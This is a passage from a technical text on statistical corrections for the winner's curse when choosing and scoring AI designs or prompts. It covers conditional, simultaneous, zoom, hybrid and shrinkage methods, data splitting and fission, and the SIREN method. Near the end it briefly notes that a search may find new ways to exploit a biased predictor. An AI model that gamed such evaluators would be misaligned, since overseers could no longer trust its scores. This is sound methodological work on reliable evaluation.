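A poor predictor can make the estimate worse. If the grader's correlation with the accountant were 0.2 instead of 0.7, the corrected estimate in the example would be only as precise as 323 checks by the accountant alone, even though the accountant made 400. To avoid this, the developer can multiply all the grader's scores by a weight below 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. But estimating the best weight from the same few experiments adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025)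 prove in *No Free Lunch* that the method then beats real measurements alone only if the correlation exceeds a level that depends on the number of experiments.

Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that, if the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no such correction can cut the required number of real measurements by more than half. A frontier developer testing its most capable model may have no better judge available.

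The saving shrinks further when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound runs. The correlation between its verdicts and the real outcomes is only about 0.52, so the grader saves about 27% of the experiments. These formulas also assume that the estimate's error is roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when the experiments contain only a few failures. If the developer expects no failures, it is safer to ignore the grader and use the exact calculation for clean runs.

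## Correcting the winner's score when fresh evidence is scarce

Prediction-powered inference still requires real experiments on the winning design. Sometimes a developer can't run any, because each trial takes a year or because the search used up the only suitable test cases, and has only the scores used to pick the winner. Statisticians have several ways to correct the winning score using the same data, but most require the developer to know how the winner was chosen.

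### The winning score, given that it won

Suppose a developer compares two designs whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1. The winner scored 3.0 and the runner-up 2.8. The developer would have picked the other design if the winner had scored below 2.8, so the winner's score follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal curve with everything below 2.8 cut off.

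Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, use this distribution to correct the score, an approach called conditional inference. If the design's true value is μ, the chance that its winning score is at least 3.0 is

[1 − Φ(3.0 − μ)] / [1 − Φ(2.8 − μ)],

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The corrected estimate is the value of μ that makes this chance one half. Over many repeats, such an estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

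1. If μ is 3, the chance is 86%. A design that good would usually have won by more.
2. If μ is 1, the chance is 63%.
3. If μ is −0.3, the chance is 50%, so the corrected estimate is −0.3.

A clear winner's score needs hardly any correction. If the runner-up had scored 0 instead, a μ of 3 would give a chance of almost exactly 50%, and the estimate would stay at 3.0.

The 95% interval for the close win runs from −15.5 to 4.5. It extends so far down because a narrow win is only weak evidence against a very low true value. A design with a true value of −10 would almost never score above 2.8, but when it did, it would reach 3.0 about 7% of the time, which is too often to rule out a true value of −10. The calculation considers only the cases in which the design won, so it ignores how unlikely that win was. Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb proved that these intervals have infinite average length.

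Large searches usually end in close wins. In the running example, the best of 1,000 designs scores 4.6 on average, only about 0.4 above the runner-up. If the top two designs score 4.6 and 4.2, the corrected estimate is 3.1 and the interval runs from −4.7 to 6.3. More test items don't necessarily help, because the correction depends on the gap relative to the noise, and a search can always find closer competitors.

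Andrews and colleagues show how far off the conditional estimate can be, using a fundraising experiment by Dean Karlan and John List. A charity sent 50,083 past donors either a standard letter or a letter with one of 36 offers to match their donation. The best offer raised $1.52 per letter and the next best $1.51. The conditional estimate for the winner was −$7.49, with an interval from −$47.66 to $1.42, although a letter can't raise a negative amount.

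### Intervals that hold for every candidate

Simultaneous intervals apply the union bound to the selection scores, just as it was applied earlier to several finalists in a fresh test. There is then a 95% probability that every candidate's interval contains its true score, including the winner's. The candidates must have been fixed before anyone scored them.

With 1,000 candidates and a standard error of 1, the margin is 4.06 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for the running example's winner is about 0.5 to 8.7. Such intervals are valid but often too wide to be useful, partly because candidates with little chance of being the best widen them as much as strong ones do.

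Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce this waste with a method they call the zoom correction.

1. Take a hypothetical list of true values for all the candidates.
2. Let each score stray from its hypothetical value by a margin r, or by half the candidate's distance below the best one if that is larger. Make r as small as possible while keeping a 95% chance that every score stays within its limit.
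3. Keep the list if the observed scores are all within their limits.
4. Repeat for every possible list. The winner's interval covers all the values it has in the lists that remain.

Candidates far behind the best have such wide limits that they hardly ever break them, so almost the whole 5% error allowance is left for the contenders. Zrnic and Fithian found a shortcut that needs only one list for each possible value of the winner. For the lower end of the interval, a simple version solves

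α = Σ S(max{r, (Dⱼ − r)/3}),

where α is the accepted risk, Dⱼ is how far candidate j scored below the winner, and S(x) is the chance that one score is wrong by more than x.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 candidates score 20 standard errors below the other ten, which are close together. The zoom correction then reduces the lower margin from 4.06 to 2.81 standard errors, the same as for a search with only ten candidates. But it excludes a candidate only if that candidate trails the winner by more than four times the original margin, or about 16 standard errors. In the running example, nearly all the designs score within about 9 standard errors of the winner, so the correction does not raise the lower end of the interval. It is most useful after a search that included many plainly bad designs and measured them precisely.

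Public leaderboards fit that description better. Zrnic and Fithian applied the method to image classifiers scored on ImageNet and to language models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The method's intervals for the top model were shorter than ordinary simultaneous intervals on all four measures they tried. On one measure of strength, they could also identify a single model, ChatGPT-4o, as the best at 90% confidence.

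Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches in a hybrid method. It starts with a simultaneous interval at a stricter level, such as 99.5%, and then does the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside that interval. The final interval can never be wider than the first. In the close win of 3.0 over 2.8, the hybrid estimate is 0.4 and the interval runs from 0.0 to 4.5.

A bounded estimate can still be implausible. The hybrid estimate for the charity's best offer was $0.20, with an interval from $0.19 to $1.47, although the standard letter itself raised $0.81. Andrews and colleagues simulated the experiment 10,000 times by resampling its data. The uncorrected estimate was too high in nearly every run, by a median of $0.61. The hybrid estimate was too low by a median of $0.18, but its typical error was $0.64, so correcting the bias did not make the estimate more accurate.

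### Shrinking toward a prior

Another correction, called shrinkage, pulls each score toward the average design. In the running example, half of any score is merit, so the estimated true value for a score of 3.0 is 1.5. An analyst who estimates the prior (the assumed distribution of true values) from the scores themselves is using empirical Bayes.

Shrinkage uses the data efficiently and gives the same answer however close the runner-up was, but it can mislead when the prior has the wrong shape. Suppose half of 1,000 designs have a true value of 1 and the other half −1. The standard deviation of the true values is still 1, and the top score is about 4.0. An analyst who assumes a normal distribution will estimate 2.0, twice the true value of the best design. The estimate can also be too low. If ten of the 1,000 designs have a true value of 10 and the rest have a true value of 0, the top score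 is about 11.5, and the normal formula reduces it to 5.8.

Bradley Efron corrects for selection bias with Tweedie's formula, which doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution of true scores. The correction to a score depends on how steeply the density of observed scores is falling at that point. For a winner, the analyst has to estimate that slope in the extreme tail, where there are hardly any other scores. Andrews and colleagues tested the common version of the correction, which assumes a normal distribution, on a program that picks neighborhoods by children's later economic success. In simulations based on 50 American commuting zones, it reduced the bias but did not remove it.

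The table compares the methods on the two examples. Each entry gives the estimate, if the method produces one, and the 95% interval. The last column lists the cases over which the 95% coverage is averaged.

| Method | Runner-up at 2.8 | Runner-up at 0 | 95% of cases in which |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | Someone chose this design before scoring |
| Conditional | −0.3 (−15.5 to 4.5) | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | This design wins |
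| Simultaneous or zoom | 0.8 to 5.2 | 0.8 to 5.2 | Any design wins |
| Hybrid | 0.4 (0.0 to 4.5) | 3.0 (0.9 to 5.0) | Any design wins |
| Shrinkage | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | 1.5 (0.1 to 2.9) | A design drawn from the prior gets this score |

### Valid for this winner, or for winners on average

A method can be right 95% of the time overall and still do badly whenever one particular design wins. Suppose design A has a true value of 0 and design B a true value of 4, again with a standard error of 1. A wins only about once in 430 comparisons, and only when its score is much too high. When A wins, the simultaneous interval misses A's true value 48% of the time, but this happens so rarely that the interval is still right at least 95% of the time overall. The conditional interval is right 95% of the time whichever design wins.

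*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to illustrate the choice between a conditional guarantee and an average one. Someone who picked drug A because it won and wants to know how well it works needs the conditional guarantee. A guarantee that holds on average over possible winners may be enough for someone studying how well winning treatments do in general. In the paper's simulations, the zoom correction achieved its stated coverage on average but not for the particular winner.

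A regulator asked to approve one AI design is closer to the first position. The conditional guarantee matters most when the result is a surprise, such as an obscure variant beating a design with a long record. If nothing distinguishes the candidates beforehand, as with a thousand random variations, no winner is more suspicious than another, and the average is a reasonable standard.

### Keeping some of the information back

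The developer can avoid these calculations by using only part of the data to choose a design. In plain sample splitting, the developer picks the winner on half the test items and measures it on the other half. Ordinary confidence intervals from the second half are valid for the winner.

Splitting wastes data when every candidate has already run on every item, because half of each loser's results go unused. In the running example, choosing on half the items lowers the winner's average true value from 2.3 to 1.9 and raises the standard error of its final score to 1.4. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.9 to 4.6. The simultaneous interval on all the data starts at 0.5, so a developer who only needs a lower bound does better without splitting. Splitting, however, gives an unbiased estimate and a much more useful upper limit.

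Data fission does something similar when each design has only a single score. For a score X with a known standard error, the developer draws random noise Z with mean 0 and the same standard error, then chooses the winner by X + Z and measures it by X − Z. If the errors and the noise are normal, these two numbers are independent, and each is as precise as a score from half the data. Using X + Z/2 to choose and X − 2Z to measure is equivalent to using 80% of the data for selection and 20% for measurement.

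Data thinning divides an observation into independent parts that add up to the original. If the number of rare failures in a test follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent rare events, the developer can toss a coin to assign each failure to selection or validation. With a fixed number of pass/fail items, thinning amounts to dividing the items at random, so it offers no advantage over ordinary splitting.

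Data carving recovers some of the information that data splitting wastes. The developer chooses a design using one part of the data, then measures it on all the data, using the conditional calculation to correct for the first part's role in the choice. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the resulting confidence intervals are always shorter than those computed from the second part alone.

The same idea is useful when a little fresh evidence does arrive. Arthur Cohen and Harold Sackrowitz worked out the best unbiased estimate for such two-stage trials in 1989. Suppose the winner scored 3.0 in the search and scores 1.5 in a new test with the same standard error of 1. The simple average, 2.25, is biased upward. Cohen and Sackrowitz instead consider every pair of results that averages 2.25 and in which this design still wins the first stage. Their estimate is the average second-stage score over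 those pairs:

m − (1/√2) · φ(w)/Φ(w), with w = √2 (m − s),

where m is the simple average, s is the runner-up's score and φ is the height of the normal curve.

| Runner-up in the search | New test alone | Best unbiased estimate, with carved interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) | 1.3 (−0.6 to 3.1) |
| 0 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.5) | 2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |

The winning design's original score is nearly as informative as a second new test if the design won clearly, but it adds little if the win was close. Most large searches end in close wins, so their scores can seldom replace much fresh testing.

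Bakshi and colleagues make the choice slightly random, which leaves some information for correcting the winner's score. The developer picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(score/t), where the temperature t controls how often a weaker candidate wins. Because the developer knows these probabilities exactly, the conditional calculation no longer depends on a sharp cutoff at the runner-up's score. The developer sets t by deciding how much quality to give up. With 1,000 candidates, keeping the average loss to at most a tenth of the scores' standard deviation means setting t so that a candidate trailing the leader by that amount is 1,000 times less likely to win than the leader.

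In their simulations, this lost much less quality than splitting the data in half. Ordinary conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. The developer has to accept the first draw, though, because drawing again until a favorite wins would invalidate the interval.

### SIREN: repeated splits of a shortlist

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated splitting to prompts tuned by an automated search. Its method, SIREN, starts after the search is over and the shortlist is frozen. It needs a pool of test questions that the search did not use.

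1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and give each a weight proportional to e^(score/t).
3. Score the prompts on the other half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

A question can affect the estimate through both the weights and the scores they apply to. SIREN calculates each question's total effect, then randomly reweights the questions thousands of times to get a confidence interval. This avoids rerunning the search and was about 38 times faster than repeating the whole splitting procedure on resampled questions.

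SIREN estimates the performance of a soft selection rule, which deploys one shortlisted prompt at random using the weights as probabilities, rather than the performance of the single top prompt. Zhang and colleagues use soft weights because choosing only the top prompt makes the result jump when two prompts are nearly tied, and the interval formula doesn't account for that jump. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when only the top prompt was chosen, compared with at least 93.7% of the time under the soft rule.

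The main experiments used eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two search methods, random search and the prompt optimizer DSPy, tuned the prompts under four budgets, giving 176 combinations. The shortlists had ten or six prompts, and the evaluation pools had over 1,000 questions. The table shows how far, in percentage points, two reported figures were from the soft rule's value.

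| Questions and search method | Top prompt's score | SIREN's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 |

Much of the difference in the middle column comes from comparing two different rules rather than from the winner's curse. Scores were fractions between 0 and 1 and t was 1, so a prompt that answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly got only about 10% more weight. The soft rule was therefore close to picking from the shortlist at random. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the top prompt scored 32.4% in mathematics after the smallest random search, and the soft rule scored 21.3%. When the researchers repeatedly picked the top prompt on some of the questions and tested it on the rest, it still averaged 32.3%, so nearly all of the 11-point gap was a real difference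 in performance.

Across all the experiments, the top prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on average in this repeated test than it did originally. Some of that difference arose because selecting with fewer questions led to worse choices, so the original score was probably less than one point too high. Zhang and colleagues also compared each figure with the value of its own selection rule and found that the top prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high. However, that comparison treats the available questions as the whole population, so it counts a prompt that was lucky on them as truly good.

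How often a score misleads a developer also depends on the rule they deploy. The top prompt's score correctly showed whether the soft rule would beat the default prompt in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN's did so in 167. When the researchers judged each score by its own rule, both were right in 165. A developer who plans to deploy the single best prompt would therefore have been misled much less often than the first comparison suggests.

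Zhang and colleagues simulated equally good candidates and scored them on 500 items. The winner's curse inflated the top score by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the true score. When one team searched 50 candidates and another searched three, comparing their top scores favored the larger search 94% of the time.

SIREN's interval also excludes variation between searches, because it treats the shortlist as fixed. To see how much this variation mattered, Zhang and colleagues reran one law search ten times with new development questions and random seeds. The soft rule from a single run scored 0.5 points below the average score of the prompts returned by the repeated searches, with a 95% interval for the difference from −3.0 to 1.9. This result is too uncertain to show that the single-run score can be used in place of the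 repeated-search average.

### Choices and scores that no formula can correct

Conditional inference requires knowing what the developer would have done if the scores had been different. When the winner scores 3.0 and the runner-up scores 0, the corrected estimate stays at 3.0 if the cutoff is the runner-up's score. But if the developer had intended to keep searching until some design scored at least 2.9, the cutoff is 2.9 and the corrected estimate drops to −3.8, even though every recorded score is the same. A developer who read some transcripts, rejected a slow design and stopped when the results looked good enough can't reconstruct such a rule. The correction is easier after an automated search, because the developer can rerun the selection code on altered scores.

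Simultaneous intervals depend on the list of candidates but not on the selection rule. If a model proposes new designs after seeing earlier results, the margin must cover every design the model might have proposed, and the margin grows as quickly as it did for a reused test set. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

These methods also work poorly for rare failures, since most of them assume roughly normal errors with a known standard error. Even in the charity experiment, only about 20 people per offer donated, and Andrews and colleagues attribute the bias that remained to the skewed data. The exact calculation for clean runs, with a union bound over the candidates, is safer.

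Most of the corrections fail when the predictor is biased. In the earlier example of a partly biased predictor, retesting the winner with the predictor gave 3.4 and a real experiment gave 2.3. Conditional, simultaneous and split-sample methods are all designed to estimate the 3.4, because they treat the predictor's long-run score as the truth. Shrinkage can estimate the 2.3 if past experiments show how much the predictor's bias varies between designs. This requires the new search to produce designs like those in the past experiments, which it won't do if it finds new ways to exploit the predictor.

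Data fission can also fail unnoticed in an open-ended search. When designs are tested on the same items, the chance mix of those items affects all their scores. Adding separate noise to each score does not hide this shared effect, because a proposer who sees many noisy scores can average them and learn which kinds of item are overrepresented. Setting aside whole items before the search starts avoids this problem.
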